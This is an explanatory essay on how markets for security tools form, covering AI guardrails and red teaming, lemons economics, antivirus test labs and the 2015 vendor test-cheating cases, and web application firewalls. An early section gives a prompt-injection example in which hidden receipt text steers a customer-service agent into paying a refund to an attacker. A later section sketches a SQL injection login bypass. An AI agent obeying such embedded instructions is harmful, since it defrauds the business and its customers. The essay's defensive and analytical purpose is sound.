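# How Commercial Markets for AI Safety Tools Form, Consolidate and Shape Practice

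## What AI safety tools are sold, and why buyers struggle to judge them

Commercial AI safety tools are software and services that test, filter or monitor systems built on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Organisations buy them to protect against what a model might reveal, write or do when customers or staff use it. Most sellers call the field "AI security", and many came to it from computer and network security. Gartner (2026), a research firm that advises companies on technology purchases, forecasts that the market for securing AI will reach $4.8 billion in 2027.

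Spending on that scale does not show that the tools prevent much harm. Before signing a contract, a buyer sees a demonstration, some test scores and perhaps a certificate, and hears what colleagues at other firms chose. After signing, the buyer can't easily see what harm the tool prevented, because that harm never happened. So a seller may gain more from improving the demonstration than from improving the protection. Decades-old security markets provide some evidence on whether sellers actually do this.

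### One request through a customer-service agent

Suppose an online shop handles customer service with an agent, which is a language model that takes actions through tools. This agent can look up orders, read attachments and issue refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and attaches the receipt from an outside merchant. The merchant has hidden an instruction in the receipt, in white text, to pay the refund into the merchant's account. This is prompt injection, the hiding of instructions in material that a model reads in order to redirect what it does. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model produce what its developer or deployer forbids, such as a message that gets the shop's agent to explain how to make a weapon.

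Red teaming tests a system before launch by deliberately trying to make it fail or misbehave. People can do it by hand, but automated products write attacks in bulk, send them to the agent and have another model score the answers. The shop's engineers get back a list of the attacks that worked and an attack success rate, which is the share of test attacks that produced the forbidden behaviour. If a poisoned receipt is on the list, they can change the agent so that it refunds only the card that paid, but they won't find this weakness if the tests didn't include a poisoned receipt.

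A guardrail is software that checks a language model's inputs or outputs while a request is being processed, and blocks, changes or flags some of them. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks, sorts them partly by where they act. Some check the input before it reaches the model, some inspect the model while it runs, and some check the output before it reaches the user. To decide what to act on, some match fixed rules, some use a classifier trained on examples, and some use a second language model to classify the text. On the kettle request, an input check would have to read the receipt as well as the customer's message, and an output check would have to read the refund order as well as the polite reply. All of these checks add delay and require more computing, both of which *SoK* counts as part of a guardrail's performance.

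Monitoring means recording and analysing what a deployed model or agent does, to find or stop harmful behaviour. The shop's log shows that the agent opened the receipt, called the refund tool and named an account that no earlier order had used. A rule alerts a member of staff to the unfamiliar account. The money may be gone by then, but the engineers can use the log to see how the attack worked and add the attack to the next round of tests.

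Even a simple score such as the attack success rate can mislead. An attack on the shop succeeds only if it gets past both the guardrail and the model's own training to refuse. Wang and colleagues therefore separate the attack success rate of the whole system from the share of attacks that the guardrail lets through. Suppose the guardrail lets through 30 of 100 attacks and the model refuses 25 of those. A salesman can truthfully quote an attack success rate of 5%, although the guardrail missed 30% of the attacks and the model, which the shop already had, stopped most of those.

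### Who sells and who buys

Counts of the sellers vary widely. Dell'Oro Group, a market research firm, found nearly 60 vendors, according to IT-Online. *AI Security Startups Map* (2025), a directory maintained by Prompt Security, which is itself a seller, had 457 entries in its October 2026 version. Much of the gap probably comes from how each defines the field. Zeltser, who helped build a catalogue of AI security products, finds that guardrails and monitors for live traffic are the largest group in it.

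Start-ups such as Lakera compete there with platform vendors, large security companies such as Palo Alto Networks that sell many kinds of protection under one contract. Cloud providers sell protection alongside the models they host; the directory AI Posture Check lists Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails as an example. Model developers also supply filters, such as OpenAI's Moderation classifier. Established firms do best where they can protect something similar to what they already protect. As Zeltser points out, AI-generated code is still code, so companies that scan code for flaws extended their products to it. Gartner describes a similar split, with many start-ups selling tools to protect AI applications and control how staff use AI, and large vendors leading in governance platforms.

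The buyers inside a company want different things. A security team wants alerts that its analysts can handle. Engineers want tests that run whenever they change the agent and don't delay a release. Compliance staff need a document to show a regulator or an auditor, and a tool can produce one without ever catching an attack. Buyers also value convenience. *Bundling Threatens Independent AI Security*, a note from the investment-research firm Sacra, gives the example of Cisco, which sells red teaming and guardrails as part of its wider security range. A bank that already uses Cisco can add them at its next contract renewal instead of buying them separately. That convenience is a good reason to buy, but it is unrelated to how many attacks the guardrails stop.

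### What a detection rate leaves out

A filter or monitor's detection rate is the share of harmful requests it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests it flags. The person who receives an alert most wants to know how likely it is to be real, but they can't work that out from these two rates without also knowing how rare harmful requests are.

A hypothetical agent receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are harmful. A tool with a 95% detection rate catches 950 of them and misses 50. If its false-positive rate is 2%, it also flags 19,980 of the 999,000 harmless requests. Staff receive 20,930 alerts, of which about 4.5% are for harmful requests. The table varies one figure at a time.

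| Detection rate | False-positive rate | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 2% | 950 | 19,980 | 4.5% |
| 99% | 2% | 990 | 19,980 | 4.7% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 48.7% |

Raising the detection rate to 99% is worthwhile because it cuts the misses from 50 to 10, but it barely helps the person reading the alerts. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% makes nearly half of the alerts real. If the tool blocks requests outright, each false alarm is a harmless request that the shop turned away.

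Computer security researchers have known this for a long time. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson considered a small office whose computers wrote 1,000,000 log records a day, about 20 of them traces of a break-in. He calculated that even a detector that never missed a break-in would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Nobody had run experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms, so he drew on studies of power stations, paper mills and similar workplaces, which suggested that most operators stop trusting a device by the time half of its warnings are false.

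Buyers are also more likely to notice false positives than missed attacks. Customers complain when the guardrail wrongly blocks them, but a missed attack may leave no trace that anyone looks at. The shop could have a fair idea of its false-positive rate within weeks and never learn its detection rate. A seller who wants to keep the account therefore has a reason to make the tool block less, which reduces complaints but lets more attacks through unnoticed.

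### Lemons and silver bullets

Economists have a standard model of markets where sellers know a product's quality and buyers do not. It comes from *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), which uses second-hand cars as its example ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car).

An example with invented figures for guardrails shows the mechanism. Half the tools are good, worth 100 each to the buyer and costing 70 to supply. The other half are poor, worth 20 and costing 10. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average value of 60. That is less than a good tool costs to supply, so the sellers of good tools leave. Once buyers realise that only poor tools remain, they will pay at most 20, which still gives the sellers of those tools a profit. Good tools are no longer sold, even though each sale would have left the buyer and seller better off by a combined 30.

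The result depends on the mix of good and bad tools. If five-eighths of the tools were good, the average value would be 70 and the good sellers could just about stay. In Akerlof's own example, buyers value every car at one and a half times what it is worth to its owner, so every car ought to change hands, yet none sells. The cars' quality is spread evenly from zero upwards, and at any price *p*, only owners whose cars are worth less than *p* to them will sell. The average car on offer is therefore worth *p*/2 to its owner and three-quarters of *p* to a buyer, who refuses to pay *p* for it.

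The cryptographer Bruce Schneier thought this described his own industry. *A Security Market for Lemons* (Schneier, 2007) begins with Secustick, a USB memory stick whose maker said that it erased itself after too many wrong passwords and that French intelligence had approved it. The website Tweakers.net examined it and found no self-destruct feature and no encryption. A rival manufacturer had sent Schneier its own stick, and he could not say whether it was any better. He recalled that more than a hundred firewalls had competed in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and that the few winners were easy to set up and did not annoy people. Reviewers compared what they could count, such as packets per second. This is a practitioner's recollection, without measurements of how secure those firewalls were, but it is consistent with the base-rate arithmetic, which suggests that buyers would notice annoyance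 first.

Ian Grigg's *The Market for Silver Bullets* (2008) argues that neither buyers nor sellers of security products know whether they work. With ordinary goods, both sides have the information they need, while with used cars only the seller does, and with insurance only the buyer, who knows his own risks. Grigg used the example of a burglar alarm, whose owner can check that it beeps but not that it reduces burglaries. Hiring a burglar to test it would not help much, because the next burglar will look for the gap that the first one missed. The manufacturer has the same problem. Grigg called such goods silver bullets, meaning products that sellers present as effective without a sound basis for the claim.

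Buyers still have to choose something, and Grigg thought they buy protection from blame. After a security breach, competitors criticize the victim for whatever it lacked. A firm that has product A can be criticized for lacking B and C, so it buys those too, and so do its rivals, until they all own the same set and call it best practice. No firm then gains by dropping a useless product or trying a better one alone.

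The two accounts call for different remedies. If sellers know how good their products are, a guarantee or a disclosure rule can make them reveal it. If they don't, a guarantee is a gamble, and the market lacks a way to measure quality. Grigg conceded that his evidence was anecdotal, and how much sellers know probably varies by product. Leichter (2007), in *interesting paper on the economics of security*, a mailing-list post on the lemons argument, thought that antivirus programs could at least be tested and that the big ones were about equally good, while intrusion detection systems were black boxes that people bought on the vendor's reputation. Guardrails seem to fit both accounts in part. Their makers can see far more attacks on the product than any one customer can, so they know more than the buyer, as a used-car seller does, but they know no more than the customer about attacks that haven't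 been invented yet.

### Who bears the loss

A buyer who could judge quality perfectly might still not pay for it. Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), argued that trouble follows when the party who could protect a system is not the one who suffers if it fails. His evidence was fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, and banks there grew careless until they suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, even though they spent less on security.

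The shop loses money when the agent refunds the kettle, so it has a good reason to prevent such mistakes. If the agent instead disclosed a customer's home address, much of the loss would fall on the customer, and the shop would have less reason to pay for a tool that could prevent it.

Anderson saw the same gap inside companies. Managers, he wrote, often buy products they know to be second-rate from big-name suppliers, because that choice is the least likely to get them fired. He saw it in testing too. Under the Orange Book, an American government scheme for evaluating secure computers, the government evaluated the products and then relied on the results itself. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme, the vendor pays a commercial laboratory and can choose the one that asks the fewest questions. Anderson had worked on about half a dozen disputed Common Criteria evaluations and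 found none of them satisfactory.

### What buyers said in 2020

Most of this is theory illustrated with examples, but Debate Security's *Cybersecurity Technology Efficacy* (2020) draws on interviews. Joseph Hubback, a consultant, spoke individually with more than 100 people between April and September 2020. About half were chief information security officers (CISOs), the executives in charge of a company's cybersecurity, and the rest came from vendors, testing organisations, regulators, government agencies and boards. The interviews were confidential and began with open-ended questions.

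Ninety per cent of interviewees said that security technology has an efficacy problem, meaning it does not work as well as it needs to. But none referred to a common definition of efficacy, and many said they had never thought about how to evaluate it. One chief technology officer guessed that 80% of organisations do not really investigate whether a tool works, because they are only trying to meet a compliance objective. He estimated that another 19% question the tool and check its logs, and 1% test it fully. Other interviewees broadly supported his estimate. More than half of the CISOs cited advice from peers as a key part of their decisions, but that advice is not worth much if so few peers have tested the tools.

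The study has obvious weaknesses. It collected opinions about products and did not test any. Garrison Technology, a security vendor, paid for Hubback's time, although he kept editorial control. Garrison appears in the study among the firms that already supply the most demanding government customers, so it stood to gain if buyers became stricter. Hubback also suggested the economic explanation to the interviewees himself, after the open questions, so the agreement of everyone who saw a problem is weaker evidence for it. eSecurity Planet later reported the headline figure as about 90% of security buyers, although only about half of the interviewees were CISOs. The more useful finding is probably the narrower one, that experienced buyers had no agreed way to tell whether a tool worked. About two-thirds of the participants wanted independent and transparent assessment.

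### The case for the market

People do sell good used cars, and some security products work, which the lemons argument alone cannot explain. Akerlof himself listed institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names and licences. John Neystadt, a reader commenting on Schneier's essay, pointed out that a used-car seller makes one sale and disappears, whereas a software company hopes to sell the same customer the next version and will soon get a bad reputation if it sells lemons.

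Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when that threat is enough. The price must be far enough above cost that the lost future sales outweigh what the seller gains by cheating now. The earlier guardrail figures, treated as yearly amounts, give a simplified example. A seller who charges for the good tool but secretly supplies the poor one saves 60 a year on each customer. If customers find out after one year and all leave for good, and the seller discounts future income at 10% a year, a price of 76 is enough to keep the seller honest. That is 6 above cost and well below the 100 that the tool is worth. But if customers take five years to find out, the price has to be about 107, which no buyer would pay, so good tools disappear again.

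So market discipline depends heavily on how fast buyers learn about quality. Klein and Leffler assumed that buyers know a product's quality after one purchase and tell each other everything. Rogerson's (1981) doctoral thesis on reputation allowed for buyers who misjudge a product even after using it, which seems closer to the situation of a shop whose tool misses attacks that leave no trace.

Buyers can find out sooner which products work by testing them. The shop could run two guardrails side by side on a copy of its own traffic for a month, mix in some attacks, and pay for neither until it has the results. This is much easier than hiring a burglar to test physical security. Large and expert customers can run more detailed tests. One telecommunications CISO told Hubback that each set cost his company hundreds of thousands of dollars. Other buyers benefit if these customers publish their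 results, or if sellers know that they are testing. Competition also helps. Leichter thought that an ineffective antivirus product would fail against several established ones, because it would have to sell at too low a price to make money.

Guarantees have helped less than Akerlof's list might suggest. In *Cyber warranties*, Woods and Moore examined 15 warranties on security products and found that they currently transfer little risk from buyer to seller. The exclusions were still informative, because a company that writes down what it will not pay for has to disclose the limits of its product.

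These arguments aren't enough to establish how a particular market behaves. Buyers might learn much more from a trial on real traffic about some kinds of tool than about others, and expert buyers are more common in some trades than in others. Understanding a market therefore requires finding out, for each product or certificate, what buyers observed when they chose it and whether that tracked the harm it prevented.

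## Antivirus software and its testing laboratories

Antivirus software finds and removes malware, meaning viruses and other programs written to do harm. Unlike most buyers of security products, its buyers have long had a steady supply of published test scores. These show how many attacks a product stopped, how many harmless programs it blocked and how much it slowed the computer down.

Early products relied on signature detection. An analyst at the antivirus company picked out a sequence of bytes from a virus that no ordinary program contained, and sent it to customers, whose software searched their files for it. This method rarely mistakes a harmless file for a virus, but it can't find a virus that no analyst has seen yet, and it sometimes misses a known virus after a small change.

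### From a list of known viruses to live attacks

The natural way to test an antivirus product is to count how many known viruses it finds. In 1993 the researcher Joe Wells started the WildList, a list of viruses that volunteers had found on users' computers. Virus Bulletin, a British magazine, based its VB100 award on the list in 1998. To win, a product had to detect every virus on the WildList and raise no false alarms on a collection of clean files.

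The award gave buyers a logo that was easy to understand. But antivirus companies knew most of the test viruses in advance, because they supplied many of the reports and could get the samples. A company could pass by writing a signature for each virus on the list, so the award was little evidence that its product would detect malware the volunteers hadn't reported.

Sellers then added layers that block dangerous websites, check a program's reputation and watch how it behaves once it runs, as *A Clinical Study of Risk Factors Related to Malware Infections* (Lalonde Lévesque, Nsiempba and colleagues, 2013) describes. Scanning a folder of old viruses tests almost none of these layers. Two influential laboratories, AV-TEST in Germany and AV-Comparatives in Austria, therefore adopted "real-world" tests, in which the tester opens a live malicious web address on a computer running the product and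 checks whether the malware changes the computer. AV-Comparatives' *Whole Product Dynamic “Real-World” Protection Test* (2015) likewise explains that it tests the whole product because protection no longer comes from file scanning alone.

Vendors and testers founded the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) in 2008 to agree on how to run tests fairly. It keeps a public page for each test that follows its standard. *SE Labs Q3 2026 Endpoint Protection* (2026), for instance, lists the laboratory, the vendors and the publication date. The standard mostly concerns openness and fair treatment of vendors, so a laboratory could comply fully and still test products against attacks that few users ever encounter.

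### Who pays, and who picks the attacks

Readers usually pay nothing for the main reports, so much of the money has to come from the companies whose products are tested. According to SE Labs' *Security Evaluation Test Report Home Anti-Malware* (2026), vendors that become "partners" of the British laboratory receive consultancy after a test, detailed data that can help them improve the product, and permission to use the award logos in their marketing. Other vendors can get, free of charge, enough data to check that their result is accurate.

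This looks a little like the Common Criteria scheme that Anderson criticized, in which a vendor pays the laboratory that evaluates it. But SE Labs also tests products without their makers' permission, runs the same attacks against every product, and publishes the results side by side. If a laboratory went easy on one client, the lenient results would appear in a public table that all the client's rivals read.

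The choice of attacks is harder for an outsider to check. AV-Comparatives examines tens of thousands of malicious web addresses a year and discards many of them, according to its *Real-World Protection Test Feb-Mar 2026* (2026). It drops duplicates, sites that vanish during the test, and "grey" files that are not clearly malicious. Many other attacks fail because the test computer has all its updates. About 200 cases remained for February and March 2026. Each exclusion makes sense, but together they leave attacks that are common, working and unmistakably malicious, and these are probably among the easier ones for a good product to recognize.

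### Why the scores stopped separating products

Most well-known products now score close to the maximum in laboratory tests. *The best security solutions for Windows 11* (Selinger, 2026) reports that AV-TEST tested 14 products against more than 12,000 malware samples in March and April 2026. AV-TEST gives up to 6 points each for protection, speed and avoiding false alarms. Twelve of the 14 products scored 17.5 or 18 out of 18, and eight detected every sample. The other two products, from K7 Computing and EnigmaSoft, scored 16.5 and 14.

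Differences between the top products' scores are mostly too small to mean anything. In *AV-Comparatives Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026*, a discussion on the MalwareTips forum, a user asked why Microsoft Defender had blocked 99% of 400 attacks and ESET's product only 98.5%, a gap of two attacks. A product that truly blocks 99% of such attacks will miss four out of 400 on average, but by chance it will often miss two or six, so the ranking could easily reverse in the next round. Other users gave much the same answer.

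Perfect scores can also be misleading. A product that misses 1% of threats has about a one-in-eight chance of stopping all 200 in a two-month test. AV-Comparatives itself warns that a 100% score means only that the product blocked the widespread samples in that test.

SE Labs distinguishes products more clearly by adding a harder kind of attack. Between April and June 2026 it ran 100 attacks against each of 11 home products. Seventy-five used public malware found on the internet at the time. In the other 25, the testers acted like an intruder targeting a particular victim, trying to get into the computer, copy a document, gain administrator rights and then steal passwords or record keystrokes. The table shows five of the products.

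| Product | Public threats stopped (of 75) | Targeted attacks stopped (of 25) | Harmless items blocked (of 100) | Award |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kaspersky Premium | 75 | 25 | 0 | AAA |
| Malwarebytes Premium | 74 | 25 | 3 | AA |
| Microsoft Defender | 75 | 22 | 0 | AAA |
| Scanguard Essential | 71 | 23 | 0 | AAA |
| Webroot Antivirus | 75 | 15 | 1 | AA |

Webroot would have tied for first place if SE Labs had counted only public malware, but it let through ten of the 25 targeted attacks. SE Labs had used publicly available hacking tools for those attacks, had written no unique malware, and saw no technical reason for any vendor to do badly.

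SE Labs's awards hide much of the difference in protection between products. Scanguard let six attacks through and won the top award, AAA, while Malwarebytes let one through and came a grade lower. This happened because SE Labs gives up to 400 points for protection and up to 680 for leaving harmless software and websites alone. That weighting is defensible, since nearly everything on a home computer is harmless and people switch off software that annoys them. But a shopper who sees "AAA" on a box would probably assume it mainly measures protection. SE Labs also publishes the raw counts, so readers who disagree with its weights can apply their own.

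### The 2015 cheating cases

On 30 April 2015 AV-TEST, AV-Comparatives and Virus Bulletin jointly accused Qihoo 360, a large Chinese antivirus company, of submitting products for testing that behaved differently from the ones its customers used. Qihoo's program contained four detection engines, the components that decide whether a file is malicious, including one from the Romanian company Bitdefender and one of Qihoo's own, called QVM. According to the joint statement quoted in Graham Cluley's *Revealed*, every product Qihoo submitted had the Bitdefender engine on and QVM off. Some of these versions came from what looked like public parts of Qihoo's website. Customers' versions had QVM on and Bitdefender off by default, as described in The Register's *CHEATER! Test labs out AV vendor for using rival's engine* (2015). The laboratories expected the customers' version to protect considerably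 less well and raise more false alarms. They revoked all of Qihoo's certifications and rankings from that year.

Qihoo called the charges "without merit", according to Computerworld's *Antivirus test labs call Chinese security company cheat*. In a statement reposted on MQL5, it argued that it had openly declared the configuration when it submitted the product. South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute* reports that the company denied shipping a different version to the laboratories and that it stopped taking part in their tests. A Tom's Guide headline gives another defence: *'Cheating' Chinese Antivirus Firm Blames Cultural Differences*.

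Qihoo may have been right in a narrow sense that the program was the same, since only a setting differed. That would not have helped a customer who chose the product for its score and never opened the settings menu. Later results suggest how much the choice of engine can matter. AV-TEST's page of the company's results, *Qihoo 360*, lists two for the same program in October 2017. The program scored 1 out of 6 for protection with its default engine and 4 with the Avira and Bitdefender engines. Those scores are for a later version, so they don't measure the gap in 2015.

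A few days after the Qihoo announcement, the three laboratories acted against Tencent, another Chinese company. Tencent's customers had received the same software as the testers, but all recent public versions contained changes designed to improve the product's speed score at AV-TEST, according to the statement in Graham Cluley's *Another anti-virus vendor caught cheating in independent tests* (2015). The Register (2015) explained that Tencent's program rushed through the tests by skipping a list of files. The list seemed to change whenever the testers changed the kinds of application they used. iTnews' *Security vendor Tencent found cheating in tests* reported that the program slowed down markedly when the testers renamed their tools. The shortcut gave ordinary users almost no benefit and could have harmed them, because an attacker who worked out which files the program skipped could have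 hidden malware in one of them.

Tencent caught 99.6% of threats in a real-world test in March 2015 but placed only fifth, according to Softpedia's *Security Vendor Tencent Optimizes Antivirus for Better Independent Test Results* (2015). With so little left to gain on detection, a company that wanted to climb the rankings had good reason to work on its speed score instead. CIO's *Tencent, Qihoo antimalware firms are accused of cheating* (2015) notes that Tencent and Qihoo both finished in AV-TEST's top six in results released that March.

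The cases show that the laboratories could catch cheats and were willing to punish them, even if it meant losing a participant. The penalty may not have hurt much. Computerworld put Qihoo's 2014 revenue at $1.4 billion and noted that few people outside China used its security products, so the company could probably do without awards from three European testers. We also cannot tell from two exposed companies how many others tuned their products more discreetly. A vendor breaks no rule by studying which samples a laboratory favours and improving its detection of those first, and its customers may benefit.

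### Fifty laptops in Montreal

Laboratory tests of antivirus software leave out the user, who chooses what to download and whether to heed a warning. Lalonde Lévesque and her colleagues modelled a study on clinical trials to see how antivirus performed in ordinary use. Between October 2011 and April 2012, they followed 50 people recruited around the Université de Montréal for four months each. The participants bought identical Windows 7 laptops at a discount, with Trend Micro's antivirus and some monitoring tools installed, and used them as they liked. They brought the laptops in once a month so the researchers could look for infections that the antivirus had missed, using diagnostic software, logs and the participants' accounts of anything odd the laptops had done.

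The antivirus detected 95 distinct threats on 19 of the 50 machines, so 38% of the participants encountered malware within four months. It missed another 18 threats, which the researchers found on ten of the machines (20%). When they rescanned copies of nearly all the suspicious files they had found, several months after the study ended, the antivirus still flagged none of them.

The product's detection rate depends on what counts as a threat. Of the 18 it missed, nine were adware, installed without the user's knowledge, that did things like show advertisements or redirect searches. Seven were other unwanted software, one was definitely malware, and one was suspected malware. If all 18 count, the product caught 95 of 113 threats, or 84%. If only the confirmed and suspected malware counts, it caught 95 of 97, or 98%, which is close to what good products scored in laboratories a few years later.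 Much of the apparent gap between field and laboratory results may therefore come from grey software, which testers such as AV-Comparatives exclude but users still encounter.

Both percentages are probably too high, because malware that hid from both the antivirus and the researchers' tools appears in neither. The study also covered only 50 people, one product and one campus. With a sample that small, a result of 20% is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 11% to 33%.

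In a larger sample, the security company SurfRight scanned 107,435 users' computers over 55 days in late 2009. Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues report that it found infections on 32% of the machines with up-to-date antivirus and 46% of those without protection. At face value, machines with antivirus were about 30% less likely to be infected, a real benefit but far less than a 99% detection rate suggests. But many people run a second scanner because they already suspect an infection, so both rates are probably higher than for the general public. People who install antivirus may also behave differently from people who don't.

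Surprisingly, participants in the Montreal study with more computer expertise were more likely to encounter a threat. *Technological and Human Factors of Malware Attacks* (Lalonde Lévesque, Chiasson and colleagues, 2018), a later article on the clinical-trial approach, again linked attacks to expertise, as well as to heavy network use and peer-to-peer activity. Two people with the same product can therefore face very different risks depending on their expertise and behaviour, and no laboratory score measures this difference.

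### Microsoft gives protection away

Many home users never consult a test, because their computer comes with antivirus. Microsoft released Security Essentials, a free product for Windows, in 2009, after its paid service, OneCare, had little success. Starting with Windows 8 in 2012, it built antivirus into the operating system under the name Defender, which runs when no other antivirus is active. Avast and AVG had offered free versions before, but people had to find and install them, whereas Defender gave some protection to people who installed nothing.

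Microsoft Defender didn't protect very well at first. AV-TEST (2015) collected press coverage of its results that year, with headlines such as "Microsoft sinks in antivirus tests". By 2026 Defender scored the full 18 points from AV-TEST and stopped 97 of SE Labs' 100 attacks. It was also one of seven products, out of 20, to receive the highest award in AV-Comparatives' *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026). One contributor to the MalwareTips discussion attributed the improvement to Microsoft's investment in machine learning and the enormous amount of data it gets from Windows computers. That is plausible, and years of embarrassing headlines may have helped to motivate the investment.

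Good free protection leaves sellers with little to charge for. Avast's free version and Norton's paid one both scored 18 at AV-TEST, and each stopped 98 attacks at SE Labs. Companies responded by bundling antivirus with other services, such as VPNs and identity-theft monitoring, and by buying one another. Avast bought AVG in 2016. NortonLifeLock bought Avira, then merged with Avast in 2022 to form what is now Gen Digital. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority cleared that merger partly because Microsoft's built-in antivirus had improved enough to compete with paid products.

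The test tables can make the market look more varied than it is. Four of the 14 products in AV-TEST's spring round (Avast, AVG, Avira and Norton) are Gen Digital brands. SE Labs lists the same virus-definition numbers for Avast and Norton at both the start and end of its test, which suggests that they share much of their detection. A buyer who has a bad experience with one and switches to the other may end up with nearly the same product.

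Some sellers also had sources of revenue that their customers couldn't see. In February 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that Avast would pay $16.5 million and stop selling or licensing web browsing data for advertising. According to the FTC's complaint, Avast had collected the data through its antivirus software and browser extensions while promising that its products would protect users from online tracking. Its subsidiary Jumpshot sold the data to more than 100 other companies between 2014 and 2020. Avast closed Jumpshot in 2020 after press reports about the sales. It disagreed with the FTC's allegations but settled.

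None of this would have lowered Avast's detection rate. The laboratories measured whether the product kept other people's harmful software off the computer, and it did that well. Selling data was a harm from the product itself, and customers could observe it no more easily than a missed virus. Free distribution doesn't make such behaviour inevitable, but it means the money must come from somewhere other than users' payments.

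### Higher standards or better exam technique

Testing and bundling probably raised the minimum standard of antivirus software. Almost any well-known product now stops nearly all common malware with very few false alarms, and the default product on Windows costs nothing extra. Published scores exposed weak products, including Microsoft's, which scored poorly for years before it improved. Contrary to the lemons model, bad products did not drive out good ones, and a buyer who knows nothing about security and keeps the default gets decent protection.

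It is less clear how much credit the laboratories deserve. Microsoft had its own reasons to reduce infections on Windows, and it could see far more attacks than any tester. We can't separate the laboratories' effect from Microsoft's own efforts because we can't observe what would have happened in the 2010s without AV-TEST.

The sceptical view is that vendors learned to pass tests. Tencent's changes are direct evidence, and Qihoo's choice of engine is hard to explain otherwise. After the Qihoo case, AV-Comparatives' chief executive, Andreas Clementi, warned that misusing tests for marketing would lead to more successful malware attacks, as quoted by CFO. Webroot's results fit the same worry but don't prove it. Even if nobody cheats, a product can be perfect on a kind of threat that laboratories have tested for years and poor on one they test less.

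The evidence seems to support the first view for common malware and the second for much of the competition at the top of the rankings. Once most products pass, a higher score helps the vendor's marketing more than it helps the user, and the test becomes informative again only when the laboratory makes it harder, as SE Labs did with its targeted attacks. More field trials would be the best check on whether higher scores still mean fewer infections, but Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues acknowledge that laboratory tests cost less and give more detail. A vendor that already has a test logo for its packaging has little reason to pay for a slower, more expensive study.

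## Web application firewalls and the payment-card rule

A web application firewall (WAF) inspects traffic to a website or web service and blocks requests that look like attacks. Many companies bought one because they took card payments, and the card industry's security standard required them either to review their code or to install a WAF.

### How a WAF decides what to block

A login page typically uses a language called SQL to search a database for a user with the name and password a visitor enters. In an attack called SQL injection, the visitor might type "admin" as the name, followed by an apostrophe and two dashes. The apostrophe ends the name, and the dashes make the database ignore the rest of the line, including the password check, so the visitor gets in without a password. Programmers have long known how to prevent this by writing the page so that the database never treats a visitor's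 text as a command, but many pages still have the flaw. A web application firewall (WAF) is meant to block the request before it reaches such a page.

ModSecurity, a free WAF, uses the Core Rule Set (CRS), a free collection of attack patterns from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. OWASP CRS's *Anomaly Scoring* explains that each matching rule adds between 2 and 5 points to a request's score, depending on how serious the pattern is, and that by default the WAF blocks any request that reaches 5. One rule adds 5 points if the field stating a request's length contains anything other than digits, which is enough to block it by default. More than 50 rules cover SQL injection, so a real SQL injection attack can easily score 15 or 20. A rarer attack might match only one rule, and an operator who raises the threshold to 10 will let it through.

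Operators also choose how many rules to turn on. OWASP CRS's *Paranoia Levels* describes four settings, from a first level that hardly ever raises a false alarm to a fourth that detects almost every attack but also flags a lot of legitimate traffic. Netnea's *Handling False Positives with the OWASP ModSecurity Core Rule Set* reports more than 28,000 false alarms from 10,000 requests at the strictest level, because one request can match several rules. Operators reduce false alarms by tuning, which means writing exceptions for their site, for instance so that a customer called O'Brien can type his name. At the strictest level this can take weeks.

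Scano, Floris and colleagues measured the trade-off in *ModSec-Learn* (2024), using 5,000 SQL injection attacks and 5,000 harmless queries. They set the threshold at each level so that ModSecurity wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless queries. They then replaced the fixed points with weights that a machine-learning model had learned from 40,000 other examples.

| Paranoia level | SQL injection rules turned on | Attacks caught, standard points | Attacks caught, learned weights |
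| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| 2 | 51 | 75.5% | 99.4% |
| 3 | 58 | 68.6% | 99.5% |
| 4 | 60 | 68.6% | 99.5% |

With the standard points for each rule, turning on more rules made the WAF worse. The extra rules set off so many false alarms that the threshold had to go up to keep the false-positive rate at 1%, and more attacks then scored below the threshold. With weights fitted to the traffic instead, the same rules caught nearly all attacks. The gain may be smaller on a real site, because the training and test examples came from the same pool and attackers will try things outside it. A 1% false-positive rate would probably also be too high for a busy shop.

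A buyer who pays for a product doesn't necessarily get different rules. *ModSec-AdvLearn* (2023) lists Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare among the companies that use the CRS in their commercial WAFs. The OWASP CRS project complains that some vendors, including Cloudflare, let attacks through by setting the default threshold well above 5. Two products with the same rules can therefore protect a site quite differently, and a buyer comparing feature lists would not see the difference.

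An operator can avoid tuning a WAF by leaving it in log-only mode, where it records suspicious requests but lets them through. In blocking mode, it stops them. Log-only mode is a sensible way to find false alarms during the first weeks, but because it never inconveniences customers, nobody outside the security team has a reason to ask when it will end.

### The choice between reviewing code and buying a box

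The big card companies, including Visa and Mastercard, formed the PCI Security Standards Council, which maintains the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Its requirement 6.6 became compulsory on 30 June 2008. Businesses could either have specialists review their custom code for common vulnerabilities or install "an application layer firewall in front of web-facing applications", in the wording quoted by Ristic (2008), in *Is PCI 6.6 good for web application firewalls?*

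Ivan Ristić, who had founded ModSecurity and made his living from WAFs, noted that sales were rising, in large part because of the standard. Reviewing code is slow and expensive, so he expected most firms to pick a WAF as the "less ugly choice", and he worried they might install it and never actively use it. He thought firms should both review their code and use a WAF.

The council more or less agreed in *Application Reviews and Web Application Firewalls Clarified* (2008). The paper describes using both application reviews and a WAF as ideal, but accepts that many businesses could not afford to, and warns that installing a WAF does not by itself make a business compliant. It adds that finding and fixing flaws before a site goes live can protect it at least as well as a WAF. SC Media reported that some in the security industry had been boasting that a WAF was the best way to comply.

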